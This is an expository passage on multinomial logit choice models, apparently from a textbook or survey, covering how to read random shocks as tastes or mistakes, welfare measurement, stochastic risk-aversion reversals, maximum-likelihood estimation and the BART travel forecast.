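Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which can never happen in a random utility model. Suppose the bus is fast on 25% of mornings, and a new option yields 2 on slow mornings and −2 on fast ones. It is now worth finding out what kind of morning it is, and because the bus is better than the train on fast mornings, its share on those mornings rises from zero to 99%. Matějka and McKay use an example of this form to prove that no random utility model can always describe a rationally inattentive person. The equivalence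 that Fosgerau and colleagues prove still holds, because it concerns a fixed prior and a fixed list of options, where the weights can be treated as part of the utilities.

How freely the weights adjust is an assumption. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) adds a penalty for departing from a fixed default distribution, which makes the weight on each option a geometric average of its default probability and q_i. If only the default probability counts in that average and the default is uniform, the model reduces to the plain logit.

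### Luce's axiom

Luce's choice axiom concerns a list A and a shorter list B taken from it. For any option i in B, the probability of choosing i from A must equal the probability that the choice from A falls in B, times the probability of choosing i from B alone. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) builds on the fact that this is the chain rule for conditional probabilities. In the running example, the choice falls on option 1 or 2 with probability 0.81 and on option 1 with probability 0.51. If option 3 is removed, option 1 must be chosen with probability 0.51/0.81, or about 62%.

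Apply the axiom to a pair, B = {i, k}, once for i and once for k, and divide. The probability of the pair cancels, so the odds between i and k are the same in every list that contains both. Now pick any option r as a yardstick, and let w_i be the odds of i against r when these two are the only options, with w_r = 1. In any list that contains r, P_i = w_i P_r. Since the probabilities add to one, P_r = 1/Σ_j w_j and

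P_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j

If a list does not include r, we can add r and then condition on not choosing it, which gives the same formula with the sum over the original list. The odds exist only if all the pair probabilities are positive. Setting v_i = σ log w_i gives the logit for any choice of σ.

Someone who accepts the logit because the axiom seems reasonable knows how the odds behave, but not whether a person who chose an option with a low w_i made a mistake, so they need a separate argument to support a welfare measure.

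### Decisions that improve with time

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, treat the shocks as mistakes that shrink as people have more time to choose. In their example, a person has t seconds to choose one of four QR codes and receives a euro for each black square in it. The codes have 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares. Everyone wants more money, so choosing the code with 229 is an error. This error is easy to make. Three research assistants who had ten minutes to count the squares reported three different sets of numbers.

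In the notation used here, the probability of choosing option i after t seconds is

P_i(t) = exp(v_i/σ(t) + α_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j/σ(t) + α_j)

The α_i are initial biases, such as a memory of having liked something similar. At time zero σ is infinite and only the biases matter. As the available time grows without limit, σ falls to zero and the person chooses the best option.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also propose a brain process that would approximately produce these probabilities. The person compares options two at a time, in a sequence based on the Metropolis algorithm, a method from physics for moving randomly among possible states. Each comparison follows the drift diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choice between two options, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold.

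A simplified version without biases shows why a logit comes out. The person holds one option as the current favorite, compares it with a randomly chosen rival, keeps the winner and repeats. Suppose that the evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate equal to the difference in utility, with noise of variance 1 per unit of time, and that the comparison ends when the evidence reaches b in either direction. Rival i then beats favorite j with probability

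1/(1 + exp(−2b(v_i − v_j)))

which is the logistic function with σ = 1/(2b). After many comparisons, the chance of each option being the favorite settles down. It stays put if switches from j to i are as common as switches from i to j:

P_j / (1 + exp(−(v_i − v_j)/σ)) = P_i / (1 + exp(−(v_j − v_i)/σ))

This rearranges to P_i/P_j = exp((v_i − v_j)/σ), the logit odds. A more cautious person, with a higher b, makes fewer mistakes but takes longer. A comparison between two equally good options lasts b² on average, so halving σ by doubling b makes it take four times as long.

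The formula predicts the relative sizes of changes in log-odds, not just that people improve with time. Between time zero and time t, the log-odds of option i against option j change by (v_i − v_j)/σ(t), so σ(t) cancels from the ratio of the changes for two pairs of options. In the running example without biases, the log-odds of option 1 against option 3 should be twice those of option 1 against option 2 at every deadline. They are 1 and 0.5 when σ = 1, and 2 and 1 when σ = 0.5. Data in which this ratio changes as deadlines lengthen would refute the model.

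Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that t can also stand for experience, the number of times the person has faced the same problem. People should then choose better with practice even if each decision takes no longer. If the shocks are tastes that people already know, neither extra time nor practice should matter.

### Measuring welfare

If the shocks are tastes the person knows, the person enjoys the shock as well as the systematic utility, so average welfare is the log-sum (plus 0.577σ). Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen showed in 1981 that dividing a change in the log-sum by the utility of an extra dollar converts it to money, provided that this utility is constant. If a dollar adds 0.5 to utility, the earlier rise of 0.052 in the log-sum, from improving option 1, is worth about 10 cents per person. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) treats the shock as varying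 across one person's decisions, in which case the log-sum measures that person's average welfare.

If the shocks are mistakes, the person experiences only the systematic utility of the chosen option, and average welfare is Σ_i P_i v_i. With control costs, welfare is this average minus the cost of effort, which equals the log-sum minus σ log J. Rational inattention with equal weights gives the same expression, averaged over the prior. The next table shows how these measures respond to two changes in the running example.

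| Reading | Welfare measure | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1, option 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tastes | Log-sum | 1.68 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| Mistakes | Σ P_i v_i | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Control costs | Log-sum − σ log J | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Halving σ lowers welfare if the shocks are known tastes, because those tastes then add less to the utility people get from what they choose. It raises welfare under the other two interpretations. Manski and Sheshinski prove that when the shocks are mistakes, average welfare rises with 1/σ at a rate equal to the variance of the systematic utility of the chosen option.

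Removing option 3 also hurts under known tastes and helps otherwise. When shocks are mistakes, removing an option raises Σ_i P_i v_i exactly when the option's systematic utility is below the current average, because the odds among the other options don't change. Here the average is 0.66, so removing option 2 would help as well. A planner who forced everyone to take option 1 would raise welfare from 0.66 to 1 if the shocks were mistakes, and lower it from 1.68 to 1 if they were tastes. Manski and Sheshinski are still wary of such policies, because systematic utilities differ from person to person and a planner would need to know how both preferences and errors vary across the population, which planners rarely do.

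Improving an option can also backfire if people make mistakes. Under known tastes or control costs, a small improvement in option i is worth P_i times its size. Under mistakes it is worth

P_i · (1 + (v_i − Σ_j P_j v_j)/σ)

times its size, which is negative for an option more than σ below the average. With two options, v = (3, 0) and σ = 1, raising the worse one to 0.1 lowers average welfare by about 0.009. The people who already choose it gain a little, but it lures others away from an option that is much better for them.

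Known tastes and control costs give the same welfare change when the list of options and σ stay the same, because σ log J cancels. They give different welfare changes when the list grows, because with known tastes each new option is another chance of a large shock, which makes variety valuable in itself. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) follows a common convention and subtracts the expected value of the largest shock from the expected utility of the best option. For the logit, this also removes σ log J. The convention is harmless for a fixed list, but using it to compare lists of different lengths would leave out the value of variety.

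The shocks may well combine real tastes and error. If a share θ of each shock is real taste and the rest is error, average welfare is Σ_i P_i v_i + θσH(P), up to a constant. In the example, this ranges from 0.66 to 1.68 depending on θ, while the choice probabilities are the same for every θ. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) acknowledges that errors may account for much of the variation in observed choices and that ignoring them could bias welfare estimates.

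### Evidence that could separate the readings

Every interpretation of the shocks fits a single round of choices from one list equally well, but asking the same person to choose twice can help distinguish them. If the shocks are lasting tastes, the two choices should always agree. If the shocks are drawn afresh on each occasion, the choices agree with probability Σ_i P_i², which is 39% in the running example. A low rate of agreement would rule out lasting tastes, but it would not separate passing moods from mistakes, since someone who chooses fish on Monday and soup on Tuesday may have wanted each at the time. Tasks with a correct answer, such as the QR codes, can show that people make mistakes, but the size of those mistakes may not carry over to choosing dinner.

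Response times can also help distinguish mistakes from tastes. In the drift diffusion model, people take longer to choose between options that are close in utility, and they choose worse options more often when the deadline is tighter. But a slow decision does not prove that the final choice is a mistake, because a person may need time to work out what they prefer. If randomly varying the deadline changes people's choices, that is better evidence that the shocks are not tastes people know from the start.

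The most direct test is to change the cost of information while leaving the payoffs alone. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) does this with data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the model, workers have their own tastes for a task but must make an effort to learn them, for example by working out how hard a recording would be to transcribe. The posted reward shifts the payoff, and the task description shifts the cost of information. Estimated information costs are close to zero when the description specifies both what to do and how much of it there is.

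| Cost of information | Average probability of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
| Halved | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

If workers already knew their tastes, making information easier to get would change nothing. Workers see the wage without effort, so they have more reason to rely on it when everything else is hard to learn. This is why the elasticity falls as information becomes easier to get, even though a smaller σ usually makes choices more sensitive to utility. The figures are predictions of the fitted model, and they depend on the assumption that a description changes only how hard it is to get information. A vague description might also make workers suspect that the employer is careless or slow to pay, which would lower the payoff they expect.

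Retail promotions provide a similar test. Wang describes work by Joo (2023) on promotions that inform shoppers about a product without changing how much they would enjoy it. If such a promotion raises sales at an unchanged price, the shoppers were not fully informed about the product beforehand.

If attention takes effort, raising the stakes should also make people more careful. A logit with a fixed σ already predicts less random choices when the utility differences grow, so evidence of greater care has to come from a fall in σ itself. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* reports that in choices between sooner and later rewards, the estimate of 1/σ rose with the size of the rewards, meaning that σ fell. The same pattern would appear without any change in attention if the model treated utility as proportional to money when it actually rises faster.

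## Setting the scale and reading responses to utility differences

Whatever the shocks stand for, σ determines how strongly choices respond to utilities. The logit odds of option i against option j are exp((v_i − v_j)/σ), so the log-odds are

log(P_i/P_j) = (v_i − v_j)/σ

The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their systematic utilities v_i, so a gap of 1 has the same effect whether the utilities are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. If utility is measured in dollars, a person in the model is as likely to pass up a $1 saving on a $5 sandwich as on a $1,000 television. A modeler who thinks people respond to percentage differences can instead let v_i be the logarithm of the amount, so that equal ratios have equal effects.

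It helps to measure gaps in scale units, meaning multiples of σ. For two options the probabilities are as follows.

| Gap in scale units | Odds of the better option | Probability of the better option | Slope of that probability, times σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 0.235 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

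Raising an option's probability from 10% to 90% takes 2 log 9, or about 4.4 scale units.

### The effect of a small change

The last column comes from a derivative. Write the formula as

log P_i = v_i/σ − log Σ_j exp(v_j/σ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to v_i is P_i/σ, so log P_i rises at the rate (1 − P_i)/σ. Multiplying by P_i gives the own response, and the same steps for a rival k give the cross response:

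∂P_i/∂v_i = P_i(1 − P_i)/σ

∂P_i/∂v_k = −P_i P_k/σ

The product P_i(1 − P_i) is largest at P_i = 1/2, so the own response never exceeds 1/(4σ). In the running example with v = (1, 0.5, 0) and σ = 1, option 1 has probability 0.506, so its own response is almost exactly at this maximum. Raising v_1 by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to option 1's probability, 1.6 of them from option 2 and 0.9 from option 3. The other options lose probability in proportion to their own probabilities because of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

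The same improvement can raise an option's share by very different amounts in different places. Suppose a faster bus is worth 0.1σ to every commuter. In a city where half the commuters already take the bus, its share rises by 2.5 points. In a suburb where 2% take it, the share rises by 0.2 points. An evaluator who saw only these two increases might wrongly conclude that suburban commuters care less about speed.

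### Very small and very large σ

To see what happens as σ shrinks, let v* be the highest systematic utility and divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(v*/σ):

P_i = exp(−(v* − v_i)/σ) / Σ_j exp(−(v* − v_j)/σ)

The best option contributes 1 to the sum at every σ, and the contribution of any worse option vanishes as σ falls to zero. If m options tie for best, the probability of each therefore approaches 1/m. This form also avoids numerical overflow because its exponents are never positive. With v_i = 1 and σ = 0.001, the original formula requires exp(1000), which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

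When σ is large, the probabilities are close to

P_i ≈ 1/J + (v_i − v̄)/(Jσ)

where v̄ is the average systematic utility. Choice approaches uniformity slowly, since doubling σ only halves the remaining differences. At the other end, convergence is fast, because halving σ squares the odds. A person who takes the better of two options 88% of the time would take it 98% of the time with half the σ.

For any positive σ, every option has some probability of being chosen, and the small probabilities of worse options can add up. If n options are each g scale units below the best, the probability of choosing one of them exceeds that of choosing the best when n is greater than exp(g). This takes at least three options at a gap of one scale unit, eight at a gap of two and 149 at a gap of five.

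Suppose a chess player has one winning move and each losing move is three scale units worse. Against a single losing move, the player would choose the winning move 95% of the time. Against 30 losing moves, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 30 exp(−3)), or 40%. Keeping it at 95% would require a gap of 6.3 scale units instead of 2.9. A similar calculation is reasonable for a diner choosing among 30 slightly inferior dishes, who may well love one of them for unrecorded reasons. It is much less reasonable for chess if the 30 moves are obvious blunders that any player dismisses together.

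### Choices identify only v/σ

Doubling all the v_i and σ leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot identify them separately. With J options, choice data can identify at most J − 1 utility differences, each divided by σ. Analysts therefore usually set σ = 1 and the utility of one option to zero. An estimated coefficient on travel time is then the effect of time on utility divided by the true σ. If that coefficient is twice as large in Boston as in Chicago, Bostonians may dislike travel time twice as much, or the unrecorded part of their utility may vary half as much. The ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient does not have this ambiguity, because σ cancels.

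Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, illustrates this freedom with a well-known 1994 experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme, which used gambles over four amounts of money. A logit based on expected utility has five unknowns, the utilities of the four amounts and σ, but the choices identify only three. Hey and Orme set the utility of the lowest amount to 0 and σ to 1, while Wilcox sets the lowest two utilities to 0 and 1 and estimates σ. Both versions fit a single person's choices equally well.

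If the systematic utilities are already in dollars, σ is in dollars too, and the modeler needs one further fact to calibrate it. The simplest is how often people choose an option that is better by a known amount D. If a share s choose it,

σ = D / log(s/(1 − s))

Suppose two roads are alike except for a $2 toll, and 70% of drivers take the free one. Then σ = 2/ln(0.7/0.3), or about $2.36.

A laboratory can also measure how often people switch when they face the same pair twice. If the shocks are new each time, the probability of switching is r = 2P(1 − P), which gives

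P = (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2

for the better option. A switching rate of 25% implies P = 0.85 and a gap of 1.76 scale units, so if the better option is worth $1 more, σ is about $0.57. Wilcox notes that people in such experiments switch often even when only minutes separate the two choices. Any part of the shock that persists between the two occasions reduces switching, however, and makes σ look smaller than it is.

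Outside the laboratory, an elasticity is often easier to find. If a cost c_i enters utility dollar for dollar, the own response implies that a 1% rise in the cost lowers the option's probability by c_i(1 − P_i)/σ percent. With a $3 fare, a 20% share for the bus and an elasticity of −0.4,

σ = 3 × 0.8/0.4 = $6

A useful check is the change in relative cost needed to move the bus's share from 10% to 90%. With σ = $6, that change is about $26. If that seems far too much for a short trip, the elasticity may come from people who could not easily change their plans, or the logit may describe large changes poorly.

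### Multiplying the stakes by ten

With σ fixed, multiplying every v_i by ten multiplies the log-odds by ten, which has the same effect as dividing σ by ten. If people chose an option over a single rival 60% of the time before, they now choose it 98% of the time, and if they chose it 51% of the time, they now choose it 60% of the time. In the running example, the probability of choosing option 1 rises from 51% to 99.3%.

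This assumes that utility is proportional to money. A common alternative is utility with constant relative risk aversion, ρ:

u(m) = m^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ), or log m when ρ = 1

A person with ρ = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher ρ means more caution. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies every utility difference by 10^(1−ρ). An option chosen 60% of the time is then chosen 78% of the time if ρ = 0.5, still 60% if ρ = 1, and only 51% if ρ = 2. In the last case, raising the stakes makes the person almost indifferent. Few modelers would intend that prediction, which results from holding σ fixed in units of utility even though those units are arbitrary.

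Raising the stakes may also change preferences. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people how much they would pay for a lottery. The relative risk premium, which is the proportional gap between the lottery's average payoff and the price people would pay, changed systematically with the size of the prize and even changed sign. Under constant relative risk aversion, it would stay the same. A σ calibrated with small prizes may mispredict choices over large ones for this reason too, so a modeler who needs such predictions should calibrate at more than one level of stakes.

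### Do choices vary smoothly with utility differences?

The first laboratory evidence came from Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who received a dollar to gamble with at the start of each session. They saw a hand of poker dice and could bet 5 cents on beating it with a roll of five dice. Winning paid between 2.5 cents and $5.07, and the subjects knew the odds.

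Mosteller and Nogee borrowed Thurstone's idea that judgments fluctuate and called a person indifferent to a bet that they accepted half the time. They set the utility of no change to 0 and that of losing 5 cents to −1. If the bet wins with probability p and the prize that produces indifference is M, then

p · u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p

Mosteller and Nogee used a hand that people beat one time in six, for example, to find the prize whose utility is 5. Seven hands with different odds gave seven points on each person's utility curve. People gradually became more likely to accept a bet as the prize grew, except for one student who behaved too erratically to have a curve. Most students' curves implied risk aversion, while the Guardsmen tended to seek risk. The curves then predicted choices among more complicated bets in roughly the right direction, though less accurately than Mosteller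 and Nogee had hoped.

This is good evidence that people do not jump from always refusing to always accepting, but weaker evidence about the exact relation between frequency and utility, because the utilities came from the frequencies. In particular, the finding that people accept half the time when the utility difference is zero is true by construction.

A more recent experiment avoided this circularity. The researchers analyzed the choices of 93 university students, who each decided 170 times whether to pay 10 cents to bet that the next card from a black deck would beat a red card on display. The chance of winning ranged from 12.5% to 100%, and prizes from 10 to 120 cents. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered decisions and used it to compute utility differences in the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. On average, 27% of decisions went against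 the estimated utilities. This error rate fell from close to 50% when the two utilities were nearly equal to close to zero when they were far apart. Students also took longest to decide when the utilities were nearly equal.

The researchers then simulated 93 people who chose at random. They fitted utilities to these choices, plotted the choices against the utilities, and got a neat S-shaped curve. The curve disappeared when they fitted the utilities to one half of the choices and plotted the other half. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence for the model when the utilities were fitted to the same choices that are plotted.

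Neither experiment tested the logistic curve itself. The card experiment used normally distributed errors to estimate the utilities, and showed only that people choose the worse option less often as the utility gap widens. After a suitable rescaling, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so detecting the difference at a given gap would take roughly 9,000 choices. The proportional difference is larger in the tails. At a gap of five scale units, the logistic curve predicts that people choose the worse option 0.7% of the time, about four times as often as the normal curve predicts. Modelers who care about rare choices, such as accidents, therefore have little evidence about which curve to use.

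Choices in which one lottery dominates the other give clearer evidence against the claim that only the utility difference matters. A lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. The utility difference can still be tiny, in which case the logit predicts frequent mistakes, but people rarely choose a dominated lottery. To account for this, Wilcox assumes that with probability ω the person lapses and picks either lottery at random. Otherwise the person follows the logit, unless one lottery dominates, in which case they choose it. The rate of dominated choices is then ω/2, whatever the utility difference.

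The noise may also enter before the person computes any utility. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, attribute random choices between lotteries to an imprecise mental representation of the amounts. In the card experiment, the numerical distance between the cards had little effect on choices, but it did affect how quickly people decided. This is only a partial test, since the distance did not affect the payoffs.

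### When more risk-averse people gamble more

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that the usual way of adding shocks to expected utility can make a more risk-averse person more likely to choose a gamble. In one example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A person with relative risk aversion ρ below about 0.19 prefers the gamble, and anyone more risk averse prefers the $5. The probability of choosing the gamble should therefore fall steadily as ρ rises.

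Take σ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, the expected utility of the gamble is (0.1 × √60 + 0.9)/0.5, or 3.35, and that of $5 is √5/0.5, or 4.47. The difference is −1.12, so the person gambles with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.12)), or 25%. At ρ = 2, utility is −1/m, so the expected utility of the gamble is −0.90 and that of $5 is −0.20. The difference is only −0.70, so the probability of gambling rises to 33%, even though a person with ρ = 2 is more cautious.

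The reversal starts at ρ = 0.75, where the probability reaches its minimum of 22%. As ρ rises further, the utility function flattens, and the difference in utility between any two amounts of at least $1 shrinks toward zero. The shocks then determine the choice, and the probability approaches 50%. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same reversal happens for every pair of gambles that people can rank by risk aversion, as long as neither dominates the other and no payoff is below one unit. It also happens with any other independent and identically distributed shocks, such as normal ones, and with utility that has constant absolute risk aversion.

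They also prove that multiplying the payoffs moves the turning point down toward the level of ρ at which people are indifferent. Changing the unit of money does the same thing. Recording the payoffs in cents lowers the turning point from 0.75 to about 0.34, though the gambles are identical. Changing σ would not undo this, because dividing all the utility differences by the same number does not move the turning point.

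This makes ρ hard to estimate. With payoffs in dollars and σ = 1, a person who gambles 25% of the time could have a ρ of 0.5 or 1.15, and no value of ρ fits someone who gambles less than 22% of the time. Using the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated average relative risk aversion at 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with a method that avoids the reversal. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

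Multiplying u by a positive constant leaves a person's preferences over gambles unchanged, so expected utility theory gives utilities no meaningful size relative to the shocks. The theory therefore doesn't support defending the standard model on the grounds that a person to whom all these amounts are nearly equal in utility might as well choose on a whim, because that defense requires such a size.

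### Remedies

Letting σ differ between people can prevent the reversal for some gambles but not others. Wilcox tried this with data from Hey on 53 people who each made 500 choices among gambles over £0, £50, £100 and £150. The estimates of 1/σ rose with ρ, in a pattern equivalent to giving everyone's utility function the same slope at about £69. This was just enough to prevent the reversal for the experiment's pairs of safe and risky gambles with equal averages. The same pattern would not prevent it for gambles over £100, £150 and £200, where the utility functions of very risk-averse people are again almost flat.

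Wilcox's own solution, contextual utility, makes the noise proportional to the range of utilities in the pair. The probability of choosing the gamble becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−[EU(gamble) − EU(safe)] / (σ[u(max) − u(min)])))

where max and min are the largest and smallest payoffs in either option. The idea comes from research on perception, in which people confuse two tones more often when the experiment uses a wider range of tones. Multiplying u by a constant now has no effect, because the constant cancels.

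Apesteguia and Ballester prefer random parameters. Here the person draws a level of risk aversion, ρ plus a random term, and uses it to evaluate both options without further error. In the example, the person gambles whenever the draw is below 0.185. If the random term is logistic with scale s, this has probability

1 / (1 + exp((ρ − 0.185)/s))

which always falls as ρ rises. The table gives the probability of gambling under each approach.

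| Relative risk aversion ρ | Shocks on utilities, σ = 1 | Contextual utility, σ = 0.2 | Random parameters, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 54% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 29% | 24% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 44% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |

(The scales in the three columns are in different units, so only the pattern down each column is comparable.)

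Both remedies have drawbacks. Contextual utility guarantees the right order only for gambles over the same three amounts, and Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when there are more. A larger utility gap also need not mean a higher choice probability. Wilcox imagines a person who cares only about average payoffs and faces three gambles. C pays between 0 and 200 and averages 162, D pays between 100 and 300 and averages 160, and E pays between 100 and 400 and averages 150. C is better than D, yet the person chooses C over E less reliably than D over E, because the payoffs of C and E together span 400 and those of D and E only 300. With constant relative risk aversion, contextual utility also predicts that multiplying the stakes by ten does not change the choice probabilities. An experimenter who wants more careful choices would do better to narrow the range of possible payoffs without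 reducing the reward for choosing well.

A model with random risk aversion gives dominated choices zero probability, because they aren't optimal at any level of risk aversion. People do occasionally make such choices, and a single one in the data would give the model a likelihood of zero unless the modeler adds a lapse probability. The logit formula also holds only for choices between two gambles. With three gambles ordered from risky to safe, a person chooses the middle one when their drawn level of risk aversion falls between two cutoffs. Improving the safe gamble therefore doesn't reduce the probability of choosing the riskiest one until the middle one is no longer chosen at any level of risk aversion.

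Wilcox compared the approaches on the Hey and Orme data by fitting them to choices from two sets of payoffs and predicting choices for a third. The test was demanding because the 80 subjects chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two sets and 38% of the time in the third. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than random parameters or a fixed σ. Switching to it from a fixed σ improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by as much as 113 points. Replacing expected utility with a more flexible theory, in which people also distort probabilities, improved it by at most 21. But on the choices used for fitting, the theory of risk mattered more than the treatment of noise, and contextual utility did not fit significantly better than random parameters or a fixed σ. The gambles all had three possible payoffs, the case for which Wilcox designed contextual utility.

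A similar reversal can occur with patience, because a very impatient person puts almost no weight on any later payment. Apesteguia and Ballester consider two income streams that are identical except that one includes a $5,000 bonus in year 5 and the other a $6,000 bonus in year 10. People with annual discount rates above 4% prefer the earlier bonus, but when shocks are added to utilities, the probability of choosing the later one starts to rise again once the rate reaches 19%. This made little difference in the experimental data, where the two methods gave estimated discount rates of 27% and 26%. Apesteguia, Ballester and colleagues (2024) later developed a random-parameter model for people who differ in both risk and time preferences.

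## Fitting the model and testing how it handles added options

An analyst with a travel survey has to estimate the systematic utilities. The usual way is to write v_i = βx_i, where x_i lists the measured attributes of option i, such as cost and travel time, and β holds a weight for each attribute. With the usual normalization σ = 1, β is measured in units of the scale parameter σ.

### Maximum likelihood

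The standard estimate is the β that makes the observed choices most probable. If person n chose option c, the logarithm of that probability is βx_nc minus the log-sum, and adding over people gives the log-likelihood:

ℓ(β) = Σ_n [βx_nc − log Σ_j exp(βx_nj)]

With a single attribute, its first two derivatives are

ℓ′(β) = Σ_n (x_nc − m_n), where m_n = Σ_j P_nj x_nj

ℓ″(β) = −Σ_n Σ_j P_nj (x_nj − m_n)²

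The second derivative of ℓ is minus a sum of variances, so it is never positive and ℓ is concave. With several attributes, covariance matrices replace the variances and ℓ is still concave. Any peak a search finds is therefore the highest one, wherever the search began. The peak is unique unless some combination of attributes never differs between the options.

At the peak the first derivative is zero, so the average attribute of the chosen options equals the average that the model predicts. Suppose 100 people face three options with x = (1, 0.5, 0), and 50, 30 and 20 of them choose options 1, 2 and 3. The average x of the chosen options is 0.65. With β = 1, the model predicts 0.66, which is slightly too high, so the estimate is lower, at 0.93. Its standard error is 1/√(−ℓ″), or about 0.26, so β is still quite uncertain after 100 choices.

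Most models also give each option a constant, which stands for the average appeal of everything left unmeasured. The analyst sets one of these constants to zero, as with the utilities. A characteristic of the person, such as income, is the same for every option, so it cancels out of the comparison unless each option has its own coefficient for it. One of these coefficients must also be set to zero. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, impose both restrictions on the last option.

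With a full set of constants, the first-order conditions make the predicted shares exactly equal the actual shares in the estimation sample, so this match is no evidence for the model. Sometimes no finite estimate exists. If some β ranks the chosen option first for every person in the sample, scaling up that β always raises the likelihood, and the software will keep increasing it until it hits a limit. If nobody chose an option, its constant has no finite estimate either.

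### Forecasting a railway before it opened

A harder test of the model is to forecast choices after the list of options changes. McFadden's group at Berkeley did this with the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), built around San Francisco in the early 1970s. They surveyed commuters before the trains started running, forecast how people would travel once BART opened, and compared the forecasts with what commuters did in 1975.

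Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes a logit model with 22 coefficients fitted to 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The model implied that people would pay 2.43 times their wage to avoid time spent walking. It correctly predicted the choices of 68% of the workers, compared with 56% for assuming that everyone drives alone.

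BART added three options, which differed in how people reached the station. Train could calculate their travel times and costs, but he couldn't estimate their constants because nobody had yet chosen them. He instead used the constant for driving to the bus for driving to BART, and the constant for walking to the bus for the other two options. He then applied the model to a new sample of about 635 workers. The last two columns of the table leave out the option of walking to BART.

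| Way to work | Actual (%) | Predicted (%) | Actual, without walk to BART | Predicted, without walk to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 59.5 | 53.2 | 59.9 | 55.8 |
| Share a car | 21.6 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
| Walk to bus | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Drive to bus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Walk to BART | 0.6 | 7.5 | | |
| Bus to BART | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Drive to BART | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
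| All BART | 6.8 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls a forecast of 6.3% of work trips and an outcome of 6.2%, the figures people usually repeat. They match the last two columns, which Train obtained after BART had opened, by removing the option the model got most wrong and the four people who chose it. With every option included, the forecast was nearly double the actual share, though still closer than the official forecast of about 15%. Melvin Webber, also in Access Magazine, recalls that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. McFadden concedes that his group was partly right for the wrong reasons, since they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

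Train investigated three possible causes, one of which was IIA. He fitted two models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a type of public transport. These models overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit. Train concluded that IIA was not the main problem, although the better model removed about two fifths of the error.

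Another possible explanation was BART itself. When Train refitted the model to the later sample, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus, so something unmeasured put people off. He tested whether they valued minutes of walking, waiting or riding differently for BART and found no significant difference. The remaining possible explanation was the data. The walk times for 1975 came from a computer model of the bus network planned for 1980. Staff had deleted the bus lines that did not yet exist but had not lengthened the walks to match. Average walks to the bus were 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample, though the real network had hardly changed. Understated walk times lead the model to predict too many bus riders.

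Train called these conclusions tentative. If they are right, most of the error came from the systematic utilities, and a better distribution for the shocks would not have fixed it.

### How an added option takes its share

The forecast with seven options was possible only because the model says exactly how people redistribute themselves when the list grows. The odds P_i/P_k = exp((v_i − v_k)/σ) contain no other option's utility, so they stay the same whatever else is available, which is IIA. Let w_i = exp(v_i/σ), let W be the sum over the old options, and let a new option have weight w_new. Its share is

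s = w_new/(W + w_new)

and the probability of each old option becomes

w_i/(W + w_new) = P_i(1 − s)

Every old option loses the same fraction s of its share, so the percentage points each one loses are proportional to its share. In the running example, v = (1, 0.5, 0) with σ = 1, an added fourth option with utility 0.5 gets 23.5% of choices, taking 11.9 percentage points from option 1, 7.2 from option 2 and 4.4 from option 3.

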